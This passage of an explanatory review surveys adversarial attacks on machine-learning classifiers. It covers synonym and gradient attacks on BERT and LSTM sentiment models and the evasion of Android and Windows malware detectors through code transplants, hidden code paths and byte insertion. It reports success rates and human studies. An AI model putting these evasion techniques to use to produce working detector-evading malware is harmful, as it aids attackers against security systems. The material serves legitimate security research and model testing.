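| Copying a translation service by querying it | Yes | The attack covers one pair of languages, but such services offer over 100 languages |
| Wearing a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Yes | The patch is conspicuous and may attract attention |
| Evading a Proofpoint spam filter with a substitute model | Yes | Other parts of the filter still work |
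| Playing a sound that defeats voice identification | Yes | The attack seems to need a room of known size and contents |
| Adding text to malware so that Cylance's antivirus product passes it | No | Outside researchers reported it, and malicious use may be unconfirmed |
| Using leaked data from a face-recognition service | No | The leak came from a badly configured web service |
| Defrauding a Chinese tax office with deepfaked faces | No | The attackers obtained $77 million |
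| Copying Google's search results, which Google accused Microsoft of doing | No | Neither company needed machine learning for this |

The malware case is one of the more convincing ones. Antivirus companies sell their products to home users, so anyone can buy a copy and study how it works. Raff and colleagues think a robust model is one of the few good remedies here, whereas for most other cases they recommend ordinary measures such as stronger identity checks. Even so, they don't think malware authors generally need adversarial attacks, because it is easier to use a packer, a widely available tool that disguises a program's contents.

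Raff and colleagues class white-box evasion as impractical for most attackers, because someone who knows everything about a company's model has probably already broken into its systems and could do more damage in other ways. They class evasion by attackers who know less about the model as realistic. In the 2025 version of the paper, they add that these labels describe the risk to an average company and may not hold for a particular one.

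### How much access outsiders have

How often attackers could get the access that research assumes is partly a factual question. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about this from April to July 2023. Kathrin Grosse had earlier led the Android study.

Only 4.1% of respondents said outsiders could both obtain their model and submit inputs to it, as required for a white-box attack, the strongest form of evasion. Another 34.6% said outsiders couldn't obtain the model but could submit inputs and see the outputs, which is enough for a black-box attack. In total, 38.7% described systems that were open to some form of evasion.

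Query limits were often a further obstacle. About 37% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, and about 16% allowed fewer than 100. Eight of the 11 black-box attacks that the researchers took from an earlier review needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Grosse and colleagues note that only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. But the same attacks would also work on the roughly 24% of systems that allow more than 1,000 queries or set no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure suggests.

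The survey provides little evidence about malware detectors in particular. Only about one respondent in seven worked in cybersecurity, and most of the others probably didn't run systems that people try to evade every day. Malware authors who can buy the product they want to defeat may have much better access than the survey's averages suggest.

### Whether missing records mean missing attacks

The main reply to this view is that defenders can record only the attacks they notice. A successful evasion sets off no alarm, and even if someone later finds the file, it may be unclear why the detector missed it. For example, EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first, and it is unclear why.

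Many companies may also not be looking for attacks. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they would be to notice an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater than their figures indicate, and mention an earlier survey that did find cases of evasion in practice.

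This reply weakens any argument that relies on the small number of recorded incidents. It doesn't show that hidden gradient attacks exist, and it does little to weaken the argument about cost. The phishing pages and the contests show that people can fool detectors with simple tricks and knowledge of the file format, whether or not others secretly use more advanced methods.

Attackers prefer simple methods because they still work, but this could change as defenders try to stop those methods. In their 2023 version, Raff and colleagues predict that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, an adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector".

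## The view that sentiment attacks test models and need no adversary

Attacks on film-review classifiers don't fit easily into the dispute about malware, because these classifiers have no obvious attacker. Some researchers study the attacks instead as a way to find a model's mistakes, which can reveal what the model has learned.

For this to work, the tester has to know the correct label for each altered review. The early attacks mostly assumed that a review keeps its label when a few words change. Later researchers checked this assumption with human readers and found it was often false.

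### A gradient attack on film reviews

Papernot and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could apply sentiment analysis to messages within terrorist networks, and they used film reviews "in lieu of intelligence reports". Two of the four researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which also funded the study.

Their classifier is a recurrent neural network, which updates its state, a list of numbers, after each word:

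$$h^{(t)} = \phi\left(h^{(t-1)},\, x^{(t)},\, w\right)$$

Here h⁽ᵗ⁾ is the state after word t, x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the embedding of that word, w stands for the network's weights, and φ is the function that combines them. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long texts because the gradient tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through many steps. This network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which avoids this problem by using a memory cell that can keep or discard earlier information.

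To change the network's answer, the attacker needs to know how sensitive it is to each word. The Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities:

$$J_f[i,j] = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each entry gives the rate at which output j changes as input i changes. The loop in a recurrent network complicates the calculation, so the researchers unfolded it into a chain with one copy of the network for each word. The state after each word then depends on the state after the previous word, and the researchers could use ordinary calculus to find each word's effect on the result. Since there are only two labels, making one less likely makes the other more likely, so the attacker only needs to make the current label less likely.

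For each word, the Jacobian contains 128 rates, one for each number in the embedding. No word in the dictionary will match the ideal change exactly, so the attack considers only whether each number should go up or down. It picks the dictionary word z that comes closest to moving all the numbers the right way:

$$z^* = \underset{z \in D}{\arg\min}\; \left\| \mathrm{sgn}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sgn}(J_f(x)[i,y]) \right\|$$

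where D is the dictionary, xᵢ is the embedding of the word the attacker wants to replace and y is the current label. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the word to replace were at (0.2, 0.5, −0.1). If the rates for the label "negative" were positive, negative and positive, the attacker would want to lower the first number, raise the second and lower the third. A word at (−0.3, 0.9, −0.4) does all three. A word at (0.1, 0.4, 0.0) does only the first, so the attack prefers the other word even though it is much further away. Nothing in this rule keeps the new word close in meaning to the old one.

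The attack replaces one word after another until the label changes. It succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words per review, or about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. The number of words changed is more informative than the success rate, because the procedure has no limit on replacements. The attack used only training reviews, so the results describe the network's behaviour on texts it had already learned.

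One review reads "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the network switched its classification from negative to positive. A reader would presumably still take the sentence as negative, so the new classification is a mistake. It suggests that one strongly positive word can outweigh everything else in a short review, and that the network may be doing something close to counting good and bad words.

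Some of the altered texts are worse tests. In *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of attack on short excerpts from Yelp reviews and paid people to label the results. The raters gave only 45.9% of the altered texts their original label, below the 50% expected by chance. In one case, the attack turned the opening of a favourable review into "shuring talgolf On unpleasant Tire Company".

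Hsieh and colleagues' own method changes the list of numbers that represents a whole sentence and has another network write a new sentence from the result. Raters found these sentences more readable, but gave only 46.6% of them the original label. One review had praised a company's staff as knowledgeable. The new version called them "not knowledgeable", and the classifier labelled it negative, which is arguably correct.

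The researchers then sent the same sentences to Amazon's online sentiment service, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 61%. They probably measured accuracy against the original labels. If so, the service agreed with those labels more often than the human raters did, and some of the answers counted as mistakes were probably correct.

### Synonym attacks

Later attacks try to keep the meaning by replacing words with synonyms. One of the best known is TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues published in its final form in 2020. It works in four steps:

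1. Rank the words by influence. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's score for the current label falls.
2. Propose substitutes for the most influential word. Ordinary embeddings are a poor guide here, because "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and so end up close together. TextFooler uses embeddings that researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
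3. Filter the substitutes for meaning. The attack discards words that are too far from the original, and sentences whose overall representation has changed too much.
4. Try the remaining substitutes on the model. If one changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the most damaging substitute and moves on to the next word.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had used a slower search based on natural selection. Their attack starts with 60 copies of a review and changes one word in each. To choose a replacement, it takes the eight nearest synonyms, keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words, and picks the one that most raises the score for the wrong label. It then builds each copy in the next generation from two parents, favoring those with higher scores. For each position in the review, it takes the word from one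 parent at random, and then it replaces one more word in the new copy. The attack fails if it hasn't changed the label after 20 generations, or if it needs to change more than 20% of the words.

The target was an LSTM that labelled 90% of test reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the network had classified correctly, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler version, which made one replacement after another without a population, succeeded on 52%. In one review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" three times, "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". These changes moved the network's output from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence.

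This example reveals more than the one with "Excellent" because the new words are about as negative as the old ones. The network had evidently learned that "terrible" signals a negative review but not that "horrific" does, perhaps because fewer reviewers use that word.

Alzantot and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. The volunteers noticed some difference when they saw the altered reviews next to the originals, rating them 2.23 on average on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

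### Whether the substitutes are really synonyms

Other researchers were less satisfied with the altered texts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that each new attack had its own definition of success. They propose that an attack on a text x should count only if

$$F(x_{adv}) \ne F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad C_1(x, x_{adv}) = \dots = C_n(x, x_{adv}) = 1$$

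where F is the model, x_adv is the altered text and each C is a constraint that equals 1 when the text satisfies it. The constraints can cover meaning, grammar, the number of changed characters and whether a reader would suspect a change. Which ones apply depends on the purpose.

Synonym attacks are meant to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion. Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues did so. They asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the passing mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the other attack's. People could tell TextFooler's sentences from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

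The bad substitutes are easy to recognise. TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". Some attacks take their substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that these attacks ignore differences between the senses of a word. For example, one attack replaced "toaster", the kitchen appliance, with "wassailer", a person who drinks toasts.

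Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The attack measures how close two words are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The original version accepts substitutes with a similarity of at least 0.5. The stricter version requires 0.9 for words and 0.98 for the whole sentence, and rejects any change that adds a grammatical error. The table compares the two versions against BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which the researchers had trained further on each set of reviews.

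| Reviews | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), original | Meaning preserved, stricter | Success rate, original | Success rate, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Removing only the limit on word similarity from the stricter version raised its success rate to between 52.9% and 87.1%, so much of TextFooler's success came from words that weren't close synonyms.

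The comparison also showed that TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the attack by Alzantot and colleagues because it used looser rules about what counts as a synonym. Under the same constraints, the older attack's search succeeded slightly more often but was far less efficient. With the original constraints, it sent the model about 3,226 queries per sentence, compared with 77 for TextFooler.

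The few attacks that meet the stricter rules are the most useful to a tester. In one, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" changed BERT's classification of a sentence that recommended buying the soundtrack instead, though the review's opinion was clearly the same.

### What readers notice

A sentiment test requires only that readers would give the edited review the same label, positive or negative, as the original. The attack doesn't have to preserve the whole meaning. For example, changing "terrible plot" to "terrible acting" changes what the review criticizes but keeps its label.

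Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults. They ran nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Every altered text had changed the model's answer. Each participant labelled a mixture of altered and original texts and said whether they thought a computer had altered each one.

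| Attack | Source of substitutes or search method | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% |
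| BERTAttack | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |

FGA is a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Texts altered by FGA and three other attacks matched their labels about as well as the original texts did, with no statistically significant differences. The three attacks that use a language model to propose words did worse, probably because a word can fit a sentence without meaning the same as the word it replaces, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "The acting was good." With BAE and CLARE, almost half of the supposed mistakes may be cases where the model was right to change its answer.

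Readers thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts. When they suspected a text, they could pick out 45.3% of the changed words, and when the researchers told them how many words had changed, they found 52.4%. Unclear writing seems to have made readers suspicious. They suspected 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they found least clear and 25.5% of those they found clearest. Texts in which readers reported grammatical errors aroused less suspicion than texts in which they reported none, perhaps because readers associate mistakes with human writers.

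Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks are impractical where people read the text. TextFooler's 61.5% is a serious weakness for an attacker who has to fool both a model and a reader. It matters much less to someone testing a model, because readers gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the right label. Similarly, a 2019 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, considers texts with invalid words and obvious syntax errors acceptable only when the purpose is to make models more robust.

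But strange texts also make weaker tests. If a model mislabels "Gargantuan character interaction", the error may be poor evidence of how it handles reviews that people actually write. An error caused by replacing "terrible" with "horrific" is more worrying, since real reviewers use both words.

All these success rates come from LSTMs, BERT and DistilBERT. Today's large language models are trained on far more text and can label a review from a written instruction, without training on labelled reviews. The old rates therefore don't show how often replacing words with synonyms would change these newer models' answers. What readers noticed is easier to apply to them, because a substitution that reverses the opinion makes a bad test for any model.

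### Why mistakes can matter without an attacker

Interest in adversarial images also began without a security motive. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the game in which an image may change only by a small numerical distance to be a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Its main attraction is that new test images need no labelling. If a small enough change never alters what a picture shows, a researcher can create any number of new images from a labelled one and reuse its label.

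Sentiment attacks swap in synonyms, where image attacks make small changes to pixels, and both assume that the original label still applies. Human studies show how often that assumption is wrong for text. Image research had a different problem. Researchers treated small changes as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would also reduce other kinds of error, but the best solutions mostly trained models directly on such changes and didn't seem to help beyond them.

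Goodfellow still defended the research in two passages of separate opinion in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. In one, Goodfellow describes work on small perturbations as useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and adds that it may later matter for security.

The other passage concerns how to count errors. Gilmer and the other co-authors argue that a model that errs on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that this share is usually irrelevant. Ordinary use depends on how often the model receives an input it gets wrong. Security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether they can be repeated and whether other models share them. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered image from each starting image. Together, these images take up no volume in the space of possible images,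 yet most undefended models get them wrong, and an attacker can find them easily.

Goodfellow recommends choosing a model by estimating the conditions in which it will work. If a share p of its inputs comes from attackers, the expected error rate is

$$E = (1-p)\,e_{ordinary} + p\,e_{attacked}$$

where the two error rates on the right are for ordinary and attacked inputs. In one comparison that Goodfellow helped to produce, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The share for a film-review classifier is presumably far lower. By this reasoning, its owner shouldn't give up much ordinary accuracy for a defence, but could still learn from the attacks.

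Catherine Olsson made the distinction explicit in a 2019 essay, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*. Olsson thinks machine-learning experts usually know the difference, while journalists and people who work on policy often miss it. Olsson calls adversarial examples "highly worth studying" but finds most explanations of the danger too literal. Adversarial examples are a proof of concept. If a system's safety depends on its classifier never making obvious mistakes, one adversarial example is enough to show that the system is unsafe.

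This argument doesn't depend on how many attackers there are, because a single counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. A counterexample doesn't show that mistakes are common, or that they matter in a system that can tolerate a few. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, takes a similar position in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says that an image classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole poses no real threat, but that the mistake points to something fundamental about how machine-learning models behave.

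A model's mistakes can also surface without anyone looking for them. Suppose a website uses a model to score thousands of candidate headlines and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Some will score high because they are good, and others because the model overrates them. Like an attack, this selection picks out inputs the model gets wrong.

A test is more valuable if it helps people fix the model, and the synonym attacks have a poor record of doing so. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data. The retrained network labelled nearly all of those correctly but was no more resistant to new attacks. Morris and colleagues tried the same with 7,382 of TextFooler's texts, and separately with 825 from the stricter version, and found no significant change in robustness. Jin and colleagues, however, had reported an improvement from training on TextFooler's examples. Even so,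 finding that a network mishandles "horrific" doesn't identify the other words it gets wrong.

### The objection that papers claimed more

If these attacks are only tests, it is hard to see why so many papers present them as security research. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) complain in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that most work on adversarial text claims to reveal security problems but often follows a "security-irrelevant research paradigm", with tasks such as sentiment analysis and constraints that no real attacker would have to respect.

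Chen and colleagues identify four uses for adversarial texts: revealing security problems, evaluating models on unfamiliar inputs, explaining how models decide, and providing extra training data. Small, natural changes are important for training data, but someone posting an abusive message mainly needs it to get past the filter and remain abusive, so they can misspell words as obviously as they like. Chen and colleagues still think synonym attacks can be very useful for the three purposes other than security, if researchers construct them properly.

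TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues use the model's scores but not its parameters. Chen and colleagues argue that a real attacker would usually see only the decision, such as whether a post appears, while people who want to improve their own model can look at all of its parameters. On this argument, the usual score-only set-up suits neither real attacks nor testing very well. However, some testers deliberately treat their own models as black boxes, and a method that needs only scores is easier to apply to many different models.

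Chen and colleagues also tested the attacks on ten datasets from five areas with a clearer link to security, including spam and abusive messages. The target was again BERT, but the attacker saw only its decisions. TextFooler succeeded on 10.4% and 12.5% of texts in the two datasets of abusive messages, and on 0.2% or less in the two spam datasets. The researchers attribute the low rates to both the restricted access and the tasks themselves, on which BERT was already very accurate. High success rates on film reviews are therefore a poor guide to how well the attacks would work against a spam filter.

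The researchers' attack, which misspells words and adds irrelevant ones, succeeded on 72.4% and 64.2% of the abusive messages. Human raters scored its altered messages 1.98 out of 2 for keeping their abusive meaning, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler's. It succeeded on only 1.1% and 6.5% of the spam messages, and BERTAttack beat it on several datasets, though usually with many more queries. The researchers based their attack partly on real users' messages and partly on their own intuition about attackers, so it only approximates what real attackers do.

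The objection applies to Papernot and colleagues, who mention terrorist networks but tested their attack on film reviews. Their second experiment used sequences of random numbers, which they connect to forecasting financial markets. They acknowledge that attackers often can't obtain a model's parameters. A larger difficulty is that someone who wanted to hide a message's tone from an intelligence agency could write it differently and would not need to alter nine words of a finished text.

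Alzantot and colleagues also describe an attacker who can query the model, and they call their method practical because it took 43.5 seconds on one graphics processor for each review it successfully attacked. They don't say who the attacker would be, and they conclude by encouraging work on more robust models. Most of their findings are just as interesting without the attacker.

Even some critics mix the two purposes. Dyrmishi and colleagues introduce their study with fake news and phishing emails, but they showed readers only reviews, a limitation they acknowledge. People may well be more forgiving of an awkward word in a film review than in an email that asks for their bank details.

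## Whether an altered file is still working malware

Most of the attacks on malware detectors described so far were calculations of how to change the numbers that represent a file. Biggio and colleagues worked out which keyword counts to raise in a PDF file, and Grosse and colleagues worked out which features to switch on in an Android app. To gain anything from these calculations, a malware author needs a real program that matches the altered numbers and still does its harmful job.

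### From numbers back to programs

A detector uses a function φ, called the feature mapping, to turn a file z into a list of numbers x = φ(z), called its features. The files make up the problem space, and the lists make up the feature space. In a gradient attack, the attacker finds a change δ such that the detector would label x + δ benign, and then has to find a file with those features.

This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and for software it usually has no direct solution. Many different apps share the same list, and some lists match no possible app. For example, a feature may record that an app contains a certain network address, but not where the address is or what the app does with it. Images largely avoid the problem because an altered list of pixel values is already a picture. With software, the attacker has to try changes to the program and see which features result.

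Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attack on real objects has to respect:

- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. Many attacks on software only add material, since removing code could disable the malware.
- Preserved semantics: the altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means that both pass the same set of tests.
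- Plausibility: a person who inspects the program should take it for an ordinary one.
- Robustness to preprocessing: simple cleaning before the detector sees the file, such as deleting code that can never run, shouldn't undo the attack.

Several earlier attacks did poorly by these standards. For instance, a defender could find and delete the unused permissions that Grosse and colleagues add. Pierazzi and colleagues report that another group's earlier attempt to move code between Android apps broke most of the apps.

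In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reject the last two requirements, arguing that an attack needs only to produce a program that builds and keeps its behaviour. To their knowledge, no machine-learning malware detector does this cleaning, partly because unreachable code is hard to identify reliably. They also point out that misleading a detector and misleading an analyst are separate goals. Their argument seems right for a scanner that decides on its own, but less convincing for a system that sends uncertain cases to a person, like the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied.

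### Side effects

Adding one feature to a program often means adding others. A call to an Android function may need valid parameters, supporting code and a permission. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the sequence of changes that the attacker makes to the file, then

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

The gradient had no part in choosing η, so it can move the score in either direction.

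A hypothetical detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags any app that scores above 0. A malicious app scores 2.0. The attacker finds three features, common in benign apps, with weights of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.9. Adding all three would lower the score to 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the app would pass. But the code for the first feature needs a permission that the malware doesn't yet request, and requesting it adds 0.6. The finished file scores 0.2, so the detector still flags it.

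The first piece of code therefore has a net value of only −0.2, not −0.8. If the attacker can find another piece with a net value of −0.3, the score falls to −0.1 and the attack works. The attacker could also have aimed for a predicted score of −1.0 to leave a margin for unexpected effects. This is another reason, besides the one Biggio and Roli give, for not stopping just past the threshold.

The same code can also change another app's score by a different amount. Suppose a second malicious app scores 2.0 but already requests the permission. Its score already includes the +0.6, so adding the three pieces of code lowers it to −0.4 as planned. An attacker therefore has to check what each app already contains before reusing the same list of useful code.

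For a linear detector, this bookkeeping is easy if the attacker knows every side effect. Scano and colleagues record them in a table E, with a row for each feature and a column for each possible change to the program. An entry is +1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it does neither. If w is the list of the detector's weights, then

$$w^{\top}E$$

gives the net value of every change, as long as no two changes affect the same feature. In the example, the column for the first piece of code contains two entries of +1, and its value is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. Pierazzi and colleagues had thought it generally infeasible to work out side effects exactly in advance. Scano and colleagues managed it for DREBIN's features, mostly by matching text strings, but their changes were also much smaller.

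### Transplanting code between Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack using code from real benign apps. They identified the features that a detector most strongly associated with benign apps, found apps that had them, and extracted the relevant code and its dependencies. To estimate what other features each piece of code would add, they put it into a nearly empty app and recorded the features that appeared. They discarded pieces that, on balance, made an app look more malicious.

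For each malicious app, the attack then ranks the stored pieces of code by how much they would lower that app's score, and selects them in order until the predicted score is low enough. It skips any piece that would add more than one permission, or a permission that Android classes as dangerous. After selecting the pieces, it inserts them all at once and checks the finished app against the detector. The inserted code should never run, because it is behind conditions that are always false. These conditions are complicated enough that analysis software has trouble recognising that they are always false.

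The targets were DREBIN's linear detector and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, which limits how much any single feature can count, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and set aside 5,952 malicious ones for testing. The ordinary detector caught 5,330 of these and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. They attacked each detector using only the apps it had caught.

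They report a 100% success rate against both detectors, counting only the apps that came through the transplant without a software error. The table gives the share of apps that did, which is also the success rate if errors count as failures. In the high-confidence setting, the attack had to push the score well into the benign range instead of just past the threshold.

| Detector | Attack setting | Apps altered without a software error |
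|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Low confidence | 89.5% |
| Ordinary | High confidence | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 80.4% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 73.3% |

Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000, on a server with 48 virtual processors. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that someone could offer evasion as a service. The timings exclude the skilled work of building the system and apply to an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

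Sec-SVM, a hardened detector, forced the attack to add more features than the ordinary detector did. But a single piece of transplanted code can add many features, and the apps altered to evade Sec-SVM were similar in size and related measures to those altered to evade the ordinary detector. Counting changed features, as the l0 norm does, therefore made Sec-SVM look safer than it was.

The weakest part of the experiment was the check that the altered apps still worked. The researchers installed and started them on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Beyond that, they argued that code that never runs can't change what an app does.

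### Running the altered apps

Scano and colleagues tested that argument by running pairs of original and altered apps on a real phone for four minutes each. A program worked through each app's menus and buttons in the same order both times. An altered app passed if it caused no fatal error, ran none of the added calls, and made the security-related calls to Android functions, such as those for storage and networking, that they had recorded in the original.

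The transplant attack's original code produced only 4 altered apps from 100 attempts against the ordinary detector and none against Sec-SVM, and none of the 4 worked. After the researchers repaired one fault, all 100 apps built and installed, but every one they ran failed at startup because the tool that gathers supporting code had added faulty copies of parts of Android. Once the researchers removed these copies, the apps ran, and 32 of 50 kept their recorded behaviour according to the results table, or 38 according to the text.

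The table sets this attack beside three others, including DroidBreaker, the researchers' own. ADE dates from 2020 and AdvDroidZero from 2023.

| Attack | Altered apps that built and installed | No errors in the logs | Same recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant attack, after both repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, using apps its authors had released | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
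| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The failure of the original transplant code doesn't prove that the apps from 2019 were broken. Scano and colleagues used a phone with Android 11 and struggled to find compatible versions of the tools, even after contacting the attack's creators. The result after both repairs is more informative, because about a third of the apps behaved differently even though the added code was never supposed to run. Scano and colleagues attribute this to the conditions placed around that code. Altered apps therefore need to be run to check that they behave as before, even when the attack is designed to preserve their behaviour.

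The repaired attack also changed far more features than intended. Against the ordinary detector, the expected average was 5.0 features per app, but the actual average was 20.7. Against Sec-SVM, the expected average was 13.3 and the actual average was 26.6. The altered apps still evaded both detectors, but they grew by about 24%.

DroidBreaker makes smaller changes. It can add individual calls, permissions and addresses, and it can hide some existing ones by renaming parts of the app, encrypting addresses or making calls indirectly. Before the search begins, it tries the candidate changes and discards those that stop the app from building. With full knowledge of the detectors, it evaded both every time, changing an average of 1.0 feature for the ordinary detector and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. The averages were the same in a calculation that ignored side effects, so the difficulty of turning features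 into code barely hindered this attack. The apps grew by 0.17%.

Two of the four DroidBreaker apps that failed the test also broke when the researchers took them apart and rebuilt them without changes. In the other two, the monitoring software couldn't record all the calls. The researchers had left out apps protected by packers, so the result may not extend to malware already disguised in that way.

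Attack success rates fall when apps that no longer work are excluded. In a black-box test with 40 queries per app, AdvDroidZero got 84% of the malware past DREBIN. Scano and colleagues multiply this by the share of its apps that kept working to get 48%. The same adjustment lowers DroidBreaker's rate from 94% to 86%. The adjusted figures are estimates, because the researchers ran only a sample of the apps and assumed that evasive apps break as often as the rest.

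They also submitted altered apps to the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Signing the original apps again with a different certificate, without changing the code, lowered the figure to 22%.

### Attacks on raw bytes

Detectors such as MalConv read a file's bytes directly, so an attacker doesn't have to turn an altered list of properties back into a file. The usual method chooses replacement bytes by their embeddings, much as the attack by Papernot and colleagues chose replacement words. The attacker must also limit the changes to parts of the file that the program doesn't need.

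*Adversarial Malware Binaries* added bytes at the end of the file, the safest place for them. The program never executes these bytes, so the malicious code stays as it was. Pierazzi and colleagues note that a defender could undo this attack by stripping redundant bytes, and that its designers didn't explicitly consider whether the result looked plausible. The claim that the malware keeps working rests on reasoning rather than a test, but the reasoning is stronger than for transplanted code because the attacker doesn't have to fit anything into the existing program.

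The original MalConv reads only about the first two million bytes of a file, so bytes appended to a longer file don't affect its score. Attackers can instead write to the slack, which is leftover space between parts of a Windows program. They can also overwrite parts of the header that modern Windows ignores, or push a section of the program further back and fill the gap.

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) compared such attacks on a later version of MalConv that accepts files of up to 16 megabytes. Rullo took five files from each of 57 malware families, 285 in all, and counted how many had at least one altered version that the detector labelled benign. The white-box attacks had 15 rounds to find such a version, and the black-box attacks had 80. The black-box attacks used material from benign programs and a search that combines the more successful variants.

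| What the attack changes | Access | Files with an evading version |
|---|---|---|
| Adds space to the header and fills it | White-box | 56% |
| Shifts a section and fills the gap | White-box | 41% |
| Overwrites unneeded header bytes | White-box | 33% |
| Appends bytes and overwrites slack | White-box | 29% |
| Overwrites slack only | White-box | 20% |
| Shifts a section and fills the gap | Black-box | 96.5% |
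| Appends benign material | Black-box | 45% |
| Adds benign function names to the import list | Black-box | 21% |

Three other attacks, which changed only a few header bytes, succeeded on 3% of files or fewer. The black-box attacks give the clearest evidence that position matters. With the same kind of search and the same number of rounds, more than twice as many files evaded the detector when the attacks put new material before a section instead of at the end, though the amount of added material may also have differed. Unlike appending, inserting bytes early also moves everything after them, which may make detection even harder.

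The white-box attacks had access to much more information about the detector, yet most of them did worse than the best black-box attacks. The white-box attacks also had fewer rounds, so this result is weak evidence about the value of inside knowledge.

Rullo didn't run any of the altered files. They were meant as training data for detectors, and a broken file can still be useful for that. The percentages therefore measure how often the detector's classification changed, not how often an attacker would have had working malware. Generating the variants for one family took between 7.5 and 153 minutes, depending on the attack, and checking each one in a sandbox would have taken longer.

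### Learned evasion policies

All these attacks start from scratch on each malicious file. An alternative is to train a program on many files so that it learns a general strategy, or policy, for choosing changes. Researchers have often done this for Windows malware with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards.

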